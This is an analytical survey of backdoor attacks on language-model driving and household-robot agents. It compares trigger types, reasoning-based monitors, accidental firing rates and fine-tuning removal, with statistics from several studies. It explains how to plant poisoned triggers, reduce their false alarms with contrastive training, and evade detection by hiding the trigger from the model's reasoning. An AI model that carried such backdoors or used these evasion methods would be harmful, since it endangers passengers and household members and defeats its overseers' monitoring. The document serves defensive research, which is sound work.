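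Later results on word deletion are mixed. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) studied backdoors that add a false reasoning step, with "In arcane parlance" as one of the triggers. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, ONION reduced attack success only from 87–90% to about 64%. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested ONION against several newer attacks on a news-sorting task. After filtering, the CBA attack succeeded 26% to 50% of the time, depending on the model, while the Sleeper attack's success rate stayed at 100%.

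An attacker can also avoid rare words. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* tested triggers that keep a sentence's normal structure, and ONION missed far more of them than it caught. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* used everyday terms such as "update" as triggers for software agents. When the researchers ranked all words from most to least suspicious, these triggers came about 21st on average, while "cf", a meaningless string common as a trigger in older studies, came first. A defender deleting words in that order would, on average, remove about 20 harmless ones before reaching one of these triggers.

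### What the reasoning reveals

None of the three BALD triggers is well hidden in the model's reasoning, because the attacker trained the model to write down the invented rule. In the highway example, the model cites an "Arcane parlance rule" and misstates which of two numbers is larger. A few lines of code comparing the reasoning with the prompt would catch the error. In the published street example for the knowledge trigger, the model writes that the phrase means it must "accelerate whatever the situation". The household robot states the entire rule about the kitchen and the cutlery when it reviews its plan.

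The scenario trigger is the easiest to notice because the model can mention the backdoor's rule even when the trigger is absent. When the bin ahead is blue, the model writes that the scene does not satisfy the "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front" and then brakes correctly. A developer who checked only the decision would see nothing wrong, but one who also read the reasoning would have cause to ask why it mentioned a rule about gray bins.

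An attacker could drop the invented law, but the attack would succeed less often. With boundary scenes in the training data and no such law, the attack on GPT-3.5 succeeded on only 18% of nuScenes scenes, compared with 78% when the model used the law. A word trigger depends less on telltale reasoning, since MuTRAP succeeded without any false argument.

Jiao and colleagues didn't test whether a monitor could detect their attacks from the reasoning. Early proposals for such monitors looked for contradictions. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2024) assumes that a backdoor links the trigger directly to an answer, so the reasoning and the answer won't match. BALD's reasoning leads to the bad action, so there is no such mismatch. In Truong and Le's comparison, attacks still succeeded 60% to 64% of the time against Chain-of-Scrutiny, about as often as against ONION.

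ReAgent, the defence in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, compares each of the agent's thoughts with the action that follows. It then asks the agent to reconstruct the user's request from its thoughts and compares the result with the real request. On a database task, with GPT-3.5 and a backdoor that appeared in both thoughts and actions, ReAgent missed 4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 8% of normal runs. On a shopping task, it missed 12% of attacks and wrongly flagged 17% of normal runs.

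ReAgent would probably catch the household attack, because putting a knife on the bed doesn't match a request for a clean dish. The highway attack would be harder to catch, because the instruction, reasoning and action are consistent and only the facts are wrong. The researchers report a similar weakness with an agent that always buys Adidas when the user asks for sneakers, since the purchase still matches the request.

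A better approach is to check whether the prompt and earlier steps support each reasoning step. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small separate models to label every step as supported or unsupported. The "Arcane parlance rule" should fail this check, because nothing in the prompt defines it. One of their three attack types, in which a model applies a rule that the task never gave it, closely resembles BALD. On that type, a trained model with four billion parameters scored 94.4 out of 100, with no credit given unless every step label was right. GPT-OSS-20B scored 42.2 without the training, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra scored 99.9 with written instructions alone.

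These scores suggest that a strong model can find an invented rule almost every time if the reasoning states it. The tests used arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, and nobody has yet shown the same for driving. False alarms would also matter more in a car. If the driving model made one decision a second, a checker that wrongly flagged 1% of decisions would raise 36 false alarms an hour.

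Truong and Le instead trained the suspect model itself to point out triggers. Against backdoors adapted from BALD's word attack, the retrained models identified the trigger in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the task. They describe "In arcane parlance" as new to the model at test time, yet they also list it as an example of the phrases they trained on, so the result may be too optimistic. They designed the method for abnormal wording and didn't examine triggers that depend on a topic or situation, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to flag a grey bin.

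*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) measures whether a poisoned model can name its trigger when the trigger is absent. The BALD scenario model incidentally comes close to naming its trigger whenever a blue bin appears.

All these methods need the model's reasoning to reflect what it is doing, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open models with misleading hints. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, the model mentioned it neither in its private thinking nor in its visible answer. When the thinking did acknowledge the hint, the visible answer left it out 55.4% of the time. A monitor for a driving model should therefore read the full reasoning and not just the explanation that accompanies the decision. The study tested hints in the prompt, not backdoors, but an attacker could train a model not to mention its trigger.

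The disconnect between reasoning and answer can also work against the attacker. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) reports an attempt to poison only a model's thinking so that the false logic would spread to its answers, which seldom happened. In some outputs the model rejected the planted rule as it reasoned, and in most of them the reasoning in the answer didn't match the poisoned thoughts. BALD doesn't rely on this spread because it trains the model to produce the bad decision along with the false argument, but the finding is still a reason not to treat the written argument as the sole cause of the decision.

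Without readable reasoning, a defender has to use weaker signals. Feng and colleagues checked whether agents assign unusually high probabilities to the words the attacker wants. The difference was small and inconsistent, even when the backdoor fully controlled the agent. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) found that when backdoored models explained their answers to triggered inputs, they drew mostly on the part of the explanation they had already written and largely ignored the input. This signal is more distinctive and would fit a driving model that misreads two numbers in its own prompt, but detecting it requires access to the model's internal activity.

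### A trigger in the robot's own movements

Obidov and colleagues describe their action-history trigger, in which a walking robot stops after three particular movements, as exceptionally hard to detect. This is reasonable from the customer's position, because ONION would find no strange word in the input and a search of the room would find no strange object. The controller must also begin its output with an action command, so the customer has no reasoning to read.

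The backdoor is also hard to notice from ordinary performance. Without the trigger, the robots got out of the room in 240 of 270 trials, or 89%. Obidov and colleagues ran no trials without the hidden rule, so the backdoor's effect on this rate is unknown, but a customer would have no clean version to compare it with.

The rule is secret only from people who can't see the system prompt, where it is written in plain English, including the three movements and the command to ignore all other instructions. Anyone at the hosting company could find it by opening the prompt, which is much easier than finding a rule in a model's weights. Obidov and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms scan prompts for such conditional rules, but they didn't test this or any of their other suggested defences.

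One of those suggestions is to clear the robot's action history from time to time, which looks weak against the paper's own attack. A sequence of three movements can easily occur between two resets. To block the attack reliably, the controller would have to keep no more than two past actions, but it needs the history to stop the robot from walking in circles.

An attacker who trained the same rule into the weights would leave no suspicious prompt to scan. Obidov and colleagues didn't try this, but BALD's kitchen backdoor suggests it could work. The kitchen model's output includes a comment stating the rule, but a controller that outputs only commands would produce no such comment.

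## How often does each trigger fire by accident?

A backdoor that fires without its trigger can expose the attack and hurt people the attacker didn't target. Jiao and colleagues measured accidental firing only for the scenario trigger, using the false alarm rate on boundary scenarios. For the word and knowledge triggers, they reported only accuracy on ordinary inputs. Later studies of similar attacks fill part of this gap by reporting a false trigger rate, the share of trigger-free inputs on which the backdoor fires. Some of these studies used much easier trigger-free inputs than others, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a more precise backdoor.

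### Blue bins and grey mailboxes

The table gives the scenario trigger's attack success and false alarm rates in per cent, with the difference in percentage points.

| Test and model | Attack success | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv, GPT-3.5 | 95.1 | 13.1 | 82.0 |
| HighwayEnv, LLaMA2 | 74.2 | 22.6 | 51.6 |
| HighwayEnv, PaLM2 | 100 | 42.0 | 58.0 |
| nuScenes, GPT-3.5 | 78 | 12 | 66 |
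| nuScenes, LLaMA2 | 86 | 16 | 70 |
| nuScenes, PaLM2 | 36 | 2 | 34 |

A low false alarm rate means little on its own, because a backdoor that never fires has no false alarms. PaLM2's 2% on nuScenes is the lowest in the table, but its backdoor also failed to fire in 64% of scenes with the real trigger, and the difference between its correct and accidental firing rates is the smallest of the six. On HighwayEnv, PaLM2's backdoor fired in every triggered case and also in 42% of the boundary scenarios.

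The nuScenes rates are also imprecise. GPT-3.5's 12% is six scenes out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 24%. PaLM2's 2% is one scene out of 50, and its true rate could be as high as 10%. The test is too small to rank the three models.

On HighwayEnv, some of the false alarms may be ordinary mistakes. The backdoored GPT-3.5 chose the wrong lane in 22% of ordinary cases, compared with a false alarm rate of 13.1% on boundary scenarios. If any wrong lane counts as a false alarm, the backdoor may not have caused any of them. Ordinary mistakes don't explain all the false alarms for the other two models, because LLaMA2 erred in 6.5% of ordinary cases and PaLM2 in 19.4%, both far below their false alarm rates.

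The boundary scenes for nuScenes vary in difficulty. Jiao and colleagues asked a language model to change the colour of the bin, the object or both, and to insert the result into a street description. Scenes with both changes are further from the trigger, so they should be easier to tell apart from it. If a third of the 50 scenes had both changes and none of those set off GPT-3.5's backdoor, the six false alarms would come from about 33 harder scenes, a rate of 18%. But one of the sample sentences mentions only a grey object in the middle of the road, which could well be a bin. Jiao and colleagues don't report which changes caused the false alarms, so it is unclear whether colours or objects led to the errors.

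The overlap with the clean training scenes may also have lowered the false alarm rate, and unfamiliar streets could produce a higher one.

### What each training step adds

Jiao and colleagues also tested how the parts of their training recipe affect false alarms, using GPT-3.5 on nuScenes. Each row adds one part to the recipe in the row above. The rates are percentages of 50 scenes.

| Training recipe | Clean accuracy | Attack success | False alarms | Difference |
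|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special design | 66 | 94 | 96 | −2 |
| Rewritten reasoning | 60 | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Boundary examples | 54 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Contrastive reasoning | 64 | 78 | 12 | 66 |

With no special design, the backdoor fired in 47 of the 50 grey-bin scenes and 48 of the 50 boundary scenes. The model had learned to accelerate towards almost any object in the road. Its poisoned examples paired an object in the road with acceleration, and probably few of the clean examples paired a similar object with braking, so training didn't teach the model to distinguish objects by colour or type.

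This model had the highest clean accuracy of the four, so a developer who tested them all on ordinary street scenes would have preferred it, even though it drove at nearly every obstacle in the boundary test. Ordinary scenes seldom have an object in the lane, so those tests would rarely expose the problem.

Rewriting gives every poisoned example its own reasoning, which emphasises the grey bin in that scene. False alarms fell by 12 scenes and attack success by seven. The new reasoning tied the decision more closely to a grey bin, but the training data still had no example in which a blue bin led to a different decision.

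Boundary examples supply that contrast. They cut false alarms to five scenes, but successful attacks also fell, to nine, so the difference was still only four scenes. The model had mostly stopped accelerating at objects of any kind, probably because the triggered and boundary descriptions are almost identical but have opposite answers, and the model has to find the one or two words that differ. It is still surprising that the model favored the safe answer so clearly, since the default recipe has twice as many trigger scenes as boundary scenes.

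Contrastive reasoning, in which the model states whether the invented law applies before it chooses an action, helped most. A language model can easily tell "a blue trash bin" from "gray-trash-bin" once it has written both down. The number of scenes where the attack succeeded rose to 39, while false alarms rose by only one.

The experiment doesn't include contrastive reasoning without boundary examples, so we can't tell whether it would work alone. Each result also appears to come from a single training run. The SilentCall results varied widely with the random seed alone, so the 18% here could partly be bad luck.

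The attacker can also adjust the ratio of trigger scenes to boundary scenes. Jiao and colleagues found that a higher ratio raised attack success but made the backdoor less stealthy.

### A rare trigger among common lookalikes

A 12% false alarm rate looks low next to 78% attack success, but lookalikes may be far more common than the trigger. Suppose a fleet of cars makes 100,000 trips. On 1,000 of them a car meets something like a blue bin or a grey mailbox in its lane, and on one it meets the grey bin that the attacker put there. If the car makes one relevant decision each time, the expected numbers are

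$$1{,}000\times 0.12=120\ \text{accidental firings},\qquad 1\times 0.78=0.78\ \text{intended ones}.$$

The backdoor would fire by accident about 154 times for every time it fired as planned. The trip numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact false alarm rate. Across that rate's confidence interval, the number of accidental firings ranges from roughly 56 to 238.

Accidental and intended firings would be equally common in this example if the false alarm rate were 0.078%. To show that the rate was that low, a tester would need about 3,800 boundary scenes without a single firing, so fifty scenes are far too few.

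The backdoor would probably fire by accident before the attacker used it. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) points out that false positives can make a model's owner suspicious, even before release. A developer could look for them with only a few tests. With a 12% false alarm rate and independent results, ten boundary scenes would set off the backdoor at least once 72% of the time, and 20 scenes would do so 92% of the time. The developer doesn't need to know the exact trigger, but the test scenes have to resemble it, so the practical approach is to test many kinds of object in the road.

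The model gets a third of its street scenes wrong, so one wrong acceleration might pass as an ordinary error. But anyone who read the model's reasoning would probably find the cause, because the reasoning cites the invented law.

Accidental firing is therefore a serious weakness for an attacker who wants one crash at a particular place. It matters less to one who wants to cause general harm or discredit a manufacturer. Once the developer installs the model, that attacker doesn't have to do anything more, and the victims are whoever is near something that resembles the trigger. The harm would continue until somebody replaced the model, even if the attacker lost interest or was arrested.

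### A trigger in most of the chores

The household robot's kitchen backdoor has a common trigger, since it covers any plan that involves the kitchen and six of the ten standard tasks do. If the robot puts a knife on the bed after one of those tasks, the backdoor has worked as designed. This doesn't count as a false alarm, even though it can happen to the owner with no attacker nearby.

At the reported 85% attack success rate, one run through the ten standard tasks would produce about five such knives. If the results are independent, the chance that all six kitchen tasks would produce none is about 1 in 90,000. That conflicts with the threat model, in which the developer tests the robot on ordinary tasks and sees nothing wrong.

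Jiao and colleagues avoided the problem by using their 19 tasks outside the kitchen. This is a reasonable way to check whether the model can still plan, but a developer wouldn't know to leave out kitchen tasks.

They also report no false alarm rate for the robot. The success rate on the 19 tasks can't replace it, because a robot might complete its task and also put a knife on the bed. They didn't test near misses either, such as a meal in the dining room or a request to bring a cup without saying where it is. False alarms may be rare, because the rule depends on the kitchen appearing in the robot's own program, which is much easier to recognise than a bin in a street description. For this trigger, choosing a rarer room or object would probably do more to prevent discovery than separating the trigger more precisely from near misses.

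### Words that resemble a trigger

A rare phrase should seldom appear by chance. In the BALD highway test, the word-trigger version of LLaMA2 chose the right lane in every ordinary case, which suggests that its backdoor fired on none of them. Because the test had only about 124 cases, the true rate of accidental firing could still be as high as 3%, but there is no particular reason to think it is.

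That test doesn't show what happens with other odd phrases, and Jiao and colleagues have no boundary test for word triggers. A model trained only on "in Arcane parlance" might also react to "in legal parlance", or to any phrase that interrupts the sentence about the left lane.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested words that were not triggers in their attack on household planners, using GPT2-Large with a 1% poisoning ratio. They compared triggers from their learned distribution with conventional ones such as "cf" and "mn". They then replaced the trigger with non-trigger words and counted how often the model produced the harmful plan.

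| Number of triggers | False trigger rate, conventional | False trigger rate, learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.6% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 40.3% | 1.6% |

Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the high rates to the lack of any pattern in the conventional triggers. Ten unrelated words have little in common except their position, so the model may learn that any word in that position is a trigger. The training data makes this easy to learn, because a clean example ends with the task, such as "make coffee", while a poisoned one has something after it. If an owner said "make coffee please", the model might then produce the plan with the knife.

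The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Twenty unrelated words should make the model at least as likely to react to any word, yet the rate fell from 71.6% to 40.3%. The reason is hard to determine from one small model with no repeated runs reported. An attacker could also try adding clean examples with harmless words at the end, which would serve the same purpose as the blue bins in the scene examples, but Al Nahian and colleagues don't report testing this.

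Their test is also easier for the learned triggers than for the conventional ones. Learned triggers share a pattern, so the closest equivalent of a boundary scenario would be a word from the same distribution that the attacker didn't use in training, but the researchers describe their test words as outside that distribution. The 2.5% therefore shows that unrelated words rarely set off the backdoor, but the test doesn't measure how often similar words do. This omission matters less to the attacker than it would with bins, because made-up words like "herical" don't turn up in ordinary requests.

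Ordinary words are more likely to trigger a backdoor by accident. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that plants its backdoor through examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time with its trigger words, "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully". It also succeeded 75% of the time with "tardily" and 85% with "slower", which were not among the chosen triggers. All the rates are multiples of five, so each may rest on only 20 tests. A worried user might say "slower" to a robot and set off the backdoor just when they wanted more caution.

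### Knives, vases and traffic cones

Models that work directly from images have to recognise an object from many angles, which makes a precise trigger harder to learn. Even so, accidental firing looks rare in some early results. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) trained two driving models to brake or accelerate suddenly at a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose or a fire hydrant. The backdoor fired on between 0% and 3.7% of 1,000 unmodified nuScenes images.

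During training, each image with an added trigger object had a matching original without it. These pairs teach the model to detect whether the object is there, but not to tell it apart from similar objects, as a contrast between grey and blue bins would. The test didn't measure this ability either, because it used ordinary street images with no deliberate lookalikes, such as an orange bollard for the cone. The cone had the highest rate of accidental triggering, 3.7%, but some of the unmodified images may have contained real cones, in which case the backdoor was working as intended.

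Zhan and colleagues made this kind of contrast the main part of *BEAT*, their ICLR 2026 study of household agents. In one simulated home, an agent that sees a knife picks it up and puts it on the sofa. In the other, the agent drops a vase on the floor. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on a mixture of normal and malicious runs. In a second stage, called contrastive trigger learning, they trained it on pairs of situations that had the same history and differed only in whether the object was in view.

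The second stage trains the model to prefer one action over another. Let $h$ be the history, $v$ the current image, $a^{w}$ the action that the attacker wants in this situation and $a^{l}$ the other action. When the knife is in view, $a^{w}$ is the malicious action; when it isn't, $a^{w}$ is the normal one. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model after the first stage, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, and $G(a)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h,v)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h,v)$ for how much the second stage has raised the log-probability of an action $a$. The main part of the loss is then

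$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G(a^{w})-G(a^{l})\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of $a^{w}$ relative to $a^{l}$. Since the image is the only thing that differs between the paired situations, the model has to use it. A second term rewards the preferred action directly, which helps to keep the skills from the first stage.

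All figures below are percentages.

| Simulated home and model | Ordinary fine-tuning: attack success | Ordinary fine-tuning: false triggering | With contrastive stage: attack success | With contrastive stage: false triggering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGibson (knife), Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.6 | 7.0 | 77.9 | 0 |
| OmniGibson (knife), InternVL3-8B | 46.5 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 0 |
| OmniGibson (knife), GPT-4o | 32.4 | 10.0 | – | – |
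| ALFRED (vase), Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.2 | 22.5 | 59.2 | 0 |
| ALFRED (vase), InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 0 |
| ALFRED (vase), GPT-4o | 55.8 | 19.5 | – | – |

The contrastive stage raised attack success and eliminated false triggering in all four comparisons, whereas in the BALD recipe the attacker had to accept a lower success rate to get fewer false alarms. The contrastive stage also raised the share of normal, knife-free tasks that Qwen2-VL finished, from 10% after ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data to 18%, probably because false alarms had been interrupting its tasks.

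These results are also relevant to the row missing from the BALD experiment. Zhan and colleagues count a false trigger when the model writes backdoor reasoning, such as claiming that it sees a knife and that this satisfies the "KNIFE law". After ordinary fine-tuning, the models had already learned to cite such a law, but they often did so when no knife or vase was there. An invented law doesn't seem to be enough to prevent false triggers unless the training data also includes matched examples where it doesn't apply. The comparison with BALD isn't exact, because recognising a vase in an image is harder than reading the word "blue".

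Each benchmark has 100 trigger-free scenarios, so a model with no accidental firings could still have a true rate of 3% or 4%. Some of the published rates, such as 81.3%, can't come from exactly 100 cases, so the actual number of scenarios may be smaller. GPT-4o had no contrastive stage because OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't support that kind of training with images. In the knife simulator, boxes drawn on the image marked the relevant objects, which made the knife easier to find, but there were also no accidental firings in the vase simulator, which had no boxes. All the tests took place in simulation.

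Zhan and colleagues also didn't add lookalikes, such as letter openers, to the trigger-free scenes, so the model was trained only to distinguish a knife from no knife. Even a perfect score wouldn't prevent accidental harm, since most homes have a knife. The backdoor fired 92.3% of the time even with knives in unusual places such as bathrooms and garages, and the vase backdoor reacted to vases that looked different from each other. As with the kitchen, the owner would soon see the result.

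Earlier work on physical triggers shows that lookalikes can often set off a backdoor. The 2020 study planted backdoors that reacted to accessories people wear. With a bandana as the trigger, more than half of 26 other accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. Sunglasses seemed a much more precise trigger only because three people in the clean training data happened to wear ordinary glasses, which served as boundary examples. In new models trained to test this explanation, all 15 pairs of test sunglasses set off the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%. An attacker who contaminates someone else's dataset can't count on it containing boundary examples, and a developer who removes unusual examples may make a backdoor easier to notice.

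### Stones under a robot's feet

In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) tested near misses and ordinary inputs separately. Their trigger is the pattern of foot pressure when a simulated four-legged robot walks over a patch of small stones or low spikes. This pattern makes the backdoored planner steer the robot towards a blue cylinder that stands in for a person. Bumping into a wall, stopping suddenly or getting stuck can produce similar pressure readings, so the researchers collected 1,311 such events and labelled them with safe decisions. They had only 124 examples of the real trigger, and repeated each one six times in training.

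The backdoor fired on 1 of 80 ordinary inputs (1.25%), 6 of 80 near misses (7.5%) and 61 of 80 real triggers (76.25%). Pooling the first two groups gives a false trigger rate of 4.4%, but the same model could score anywhere from 1.25% to 7.5% with a different mix of ordinary inputs and near misses. The difference between those two groups is in the expected direction, but it is only five cases and could be chance. The 76.25% is harder to interpret because the training set seems to include all 124 trigger examples in the described data, so it is unclear where the 80 separate test examples came from.

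Zhang and colleagues argue that 76.25% understates the danger, since a robot crossing the patch gets several chances to recognise the trigger. Repeated chances also make false alarms more likely. If a robot has ten separate near misses, each with a 7.5% chance of setting off the backdoor, there is a 54% chance that it fires at least once. A walking robot might have that many bumps and sudden stops in one afternoon. The researchers measured only single decisions offline and left the rate over complete walks to future work.

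### When an ordinary scene retrieves the planted entry

The knowledge trigger can also fire in the wrong scene, usually because the retriever would pick the closest entry even if it didn't match. A blue bin could retrieve a planted entry about a grey bin, and a red Mazda without hazard lights could retrieve one about a Mazda with them. Once the trigger phrase is in the prompt, the backdoored model nearly always follows it, so the rate of accidental firing depends mainly on how often the retriever picks a planted entry for other scenes. Jiao and colleagues didn't measure that rate for ordinary or boundary scenes.

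How often a knowledge trigger fires by accident depends heavily on the store. In the street test, three of the 28 entries were planted, so a retriever that picked five at random would include at least one planted entry 46% of the time. A real retriever should do so much less often when the scene is unlike the planted entries. A larger store would offer more harmless matches, which would reduce both accidental and intended retrievals of planted entries.

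Clean accuracy gives some indirect evidence about accidental retrieval. On HighwayEnv, the backdoored GPT-3.5 with retrieval made no mistakes on clean inputs. If the planted entries were in the store during that test, which Jiao and colleagues don't specify, they were probably never retrieved, because retrieving one should have put the car in the wrong lane. But the simulator's cars have no make, and the ordinary highway descriptions may have given only lanes and times to collision. In that case, nothing in them would have resembled a red Mazda, and the test would be weak evidence about traffic with many kinds of car.

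Accidental retrievals probably don't explain PaLM2's 12-point drop in accuracy on nuScenes. All three models used the same retriever, so the planted entry would have come up in the same scenes for each of them, yet GPT-3.5's accuracy didn't change and LLaMA2 got three more scenes right. LLaMA2 was right in 80% of scenes, so the trigger fired by accident in at most about a fifth of them, not counting any where acceleration was the correct answer. That limit is weak, and it assumes that the planted entries were present.

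An attacker who can query the retriever could check for accidental firings in advance by sending it everyday scenes, then rewrite the planted entry if the retriever returned it too often. The attacker can't correct the scenario trigger this way after release. A developer who deletes the planted entry stops both the accidental and the intended firings, unless someone plants another.

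## Does further fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

Clean post-fine-tuning means training a suspect model further on trustworthy data, without knowing the trigger. It weakened BALD's word trigger but didn't remove it, reducing attack success from 100% to 58%. Training on the trigger itself, paired with correct answers, reduced it to 0%. Jiao and colleagues report both results in an appendix, along with a third defence that had no effect. The three defences differ in who applies them and what that person has to know.

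| Defence | Who applies it | What they must know | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% |
| Random word changes during training | A developer whose training data an attacker has contaminated | Nothing about the attack | 100% |
| Clean post-fine-tuning | A developer who has downloaded the model and seen a suspicious decision | That something is wrong, but not the trigger | 58% |
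| Training on the known trigger | A developer who has downloaded the model and identified the trigger | The phrase and what it does | 0% |

Clean accuracy was 100% in every row. A cautious developer could also fine-tune every downloaded model further on clean data, without waiting for it to make a suspicious decision.

Jiao and colleagues tested the three defences only on HighwayEnv and only against the word trigger, which they chose as a simple and easily detectable attack. They don't name the model, but it was probably LLaMA2, the only one of their three models whose word-trigger version scored 100% on clean highway cases in the main results. They describe the clean dataset only as small and don't say how long the extra training lasted, so it is unclear whether more data or longer training would have lowered the 58% further.

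### Why knowing the trigger matters so much

The simple model of task and trigger weights, which showed how a rare phrase takes over a decision, also explains the gap between 58% and 0%. Write the score for the attacker's answer as

$$s=w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{trigger}}\,z,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the phrase is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the trigger weight by

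$$\Delta w_{\text{trigger}}=-\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s}\,z.$$

Training on clean examples never changes the trigger weight, because $z$ is 0. If an example pairs the trigger phrase with the correct answer, $z$ is 1 and the error is large, because the model assigns a high probability to the wrong lane. The trigger weight then falls quickly.

In a real network the same weights handle clean and triggered prompts, so training on clean examples also changes the response to the phrase. That is a plausible reason for the drop to 58%. The effect is limited, though, because the backdoored model already chose the correct lane in every clean case, which left the extra training few mistakes to fix.

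Random word changes work differently because the developer makes them while the poisoned data is still in the training set. The developer inserts random words and rewrites some sentences, which teaches the model that most odd words mean nothing. But where the trigger phrase survives the rewriting, it still appears with the false argument, so the model can learn it as an exception. A poisoned share of 7.5% was enough in another BALD test, and rewriting would only make a difference if it destroyed most of the poisoned examples. The random words may even help the attacker by making the backdoor less likely to fire on the wrong phrase, much as blue bins do in the scenario training.

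Some of the backdoor may remain after training on the known trigger, despite the 0% result. If the test had about 124 cases, like the main one, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The model might also react to phrases similar to the one it unlearned. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Defenders should therefore also train against variants of the phrase.

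### A wrong lane 58% of the time

HighwayEnv has only two lanes, so a model that picked one at random would be wrong half the time. With 124 cases, the 58% has a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 66%, which just includes 50%. The backdoor may still have worked as designed in 58% of cases and failed in the rest, or the phrase may have lost its fixed meaning but still confused the model. The model's reasoning would help distinguish these explanations, since a model with a working backdoor should still cite the "Arcane parlance rule", but Jiao and colleagues don't report it.

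The difference matters much less to the passengers than to an attacker who wants to steer the car. Adding the phrase lowered the accuracy of clean fine-tuned models by at most 1.7 points on this test, but it took the treated model from no errors to errors in more than half of its decisions. An attacker who can edit the prompt can do so more than once. If the results were independent, three triggered decisions would include at least one wrong lane 93% of the time.

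### Are the other two triggers harder to remove?

Jiao and colleagues think further fine-tuning can remove the backdoor, but only after the defender identifies the trigger. They argue that the scenario and knowledge triggers are stealthy and therefore very difficult to identify. This is an inference, since they removed neither trigger and didn't ask anyone to identify one.

For the knowledge trigger, the inference is weak because the weights contain only the reaction to the phrase, not the scene. As with the word trigger, the defender needs to find a phrase, but is more likely to find it here because the prompt behind any bad decision contains the planted entry that caused it. Once the model ignores the phrase, every planted entry becomes harmless. It is uncertain whether a model that learns to ignore the phrase in a question would also ignore it in an example, but the finding that the phrase's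 position matters little suggests that it would.

The argument is stronger for the scenario trigger. A developer who sees a car accelerate towards a grey bin can't tell from that one decision whether the colour, the object, its position or the wet street caused it, so the corrective examples have to cover many ways of describing the scene. But the model's reasoning includes an invented law that mentions the colour, object and position, so a developer who reads it can write corrective examples in which the car brakes for grey bins.

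Clean data is also more likely to resemble a trigger scene than to contain a rare trigger phrase. Ordinary driving data never contains "in Arcane parlance", but it may contain bins, grey objects and things in the road, so clean training can change the weights that respond to them. The attacker's boundary scenes reduce this effect, because a model that already brakes for blue bins learns little from another example. The model still has some false alarms, though, and training that corrects them should also weaken its response to the real trigger.

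The household backdoor would probably be the easiest to remove. Further fine-tuning on ordinary chores would include many kitchen plans that don't end with a knife on the bed, so the defender would be training on the trigger without knowing it. How often the trigger appears in the defender's clean data may therefore matter more than whether it is a word or a scene. A grey bin in the middle of a lane is rare in such data, and the phrase "in Arcane parlance" is even rarer.

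An experiment could settle this by planting all three triggers in the same base model, adjusting the training until each works equally often, and then fine-tuning each model on the same clean data. For the knowledge trigger, the planted entry should always be in the prompt, so that retrieval failures aren't mistaken for removal. The clean data should come in two versions, with and without objects in the road. The test would need about 85 triggered cases per trigger to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap, such as 58% against 78%. The nuScenes test had only 50 scenes. People who don't know the triggers should also try to identify them, because Jiao and colleagues' argument depends on how hard that is. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) already uses a suitable range of triggers for software agents, from a single city name to a whole block of network addresses,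 a language or a formal tone.

### Persistence and removal in other models

Earlier work found backdoors harder to remove than BALD's 58% suggests. *BadAgent* reported in 2024 that its attacks on software agents were extremely robust even after fine-tuning on trustworthy data. In *Sleeper Agents*, also from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to switch to a hostile message or insecure code when a trigger appeared. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove those backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

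That last result seems to contradict the 0% in BALD, where Jiao and colleagues also call the successful defence adversarial. The results probably differ because BALD's corrective examples contained the real trigger and those in *Sleeper Agents* did not. Correcting a model on the wrong phrases can teach it to respond more selectively to the right one, as boundary scenes do. A defender who guesses the trigger wrongly may therefore make the backdoor harder to find.

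*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal in the models tested without knowledge of the trigger. This method changes the model's internal activity during training to bring out an unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave properly despite the change. The defender has to specify the behaviour but not the trigger. That would suit scenario triggers, because it is much easier to specify "accelerates towards an obstacle" than to list every scene that might cause it. The method still needs to be tested on a driving model.

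Another approach is to find the backdoor inside the model and disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters in which fixed trigger sequences caused English text to continue in French or German. It trained sparse autoencoders on these models to break their internal activity into simpler components. Some components identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but components that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour that follows. Removing other components, in the main stream of information that passes between layers, suppressed the switch in language. The researchers knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them, which a developer can't do if they suspect a driving model has a backdoor but don't know its trigger.

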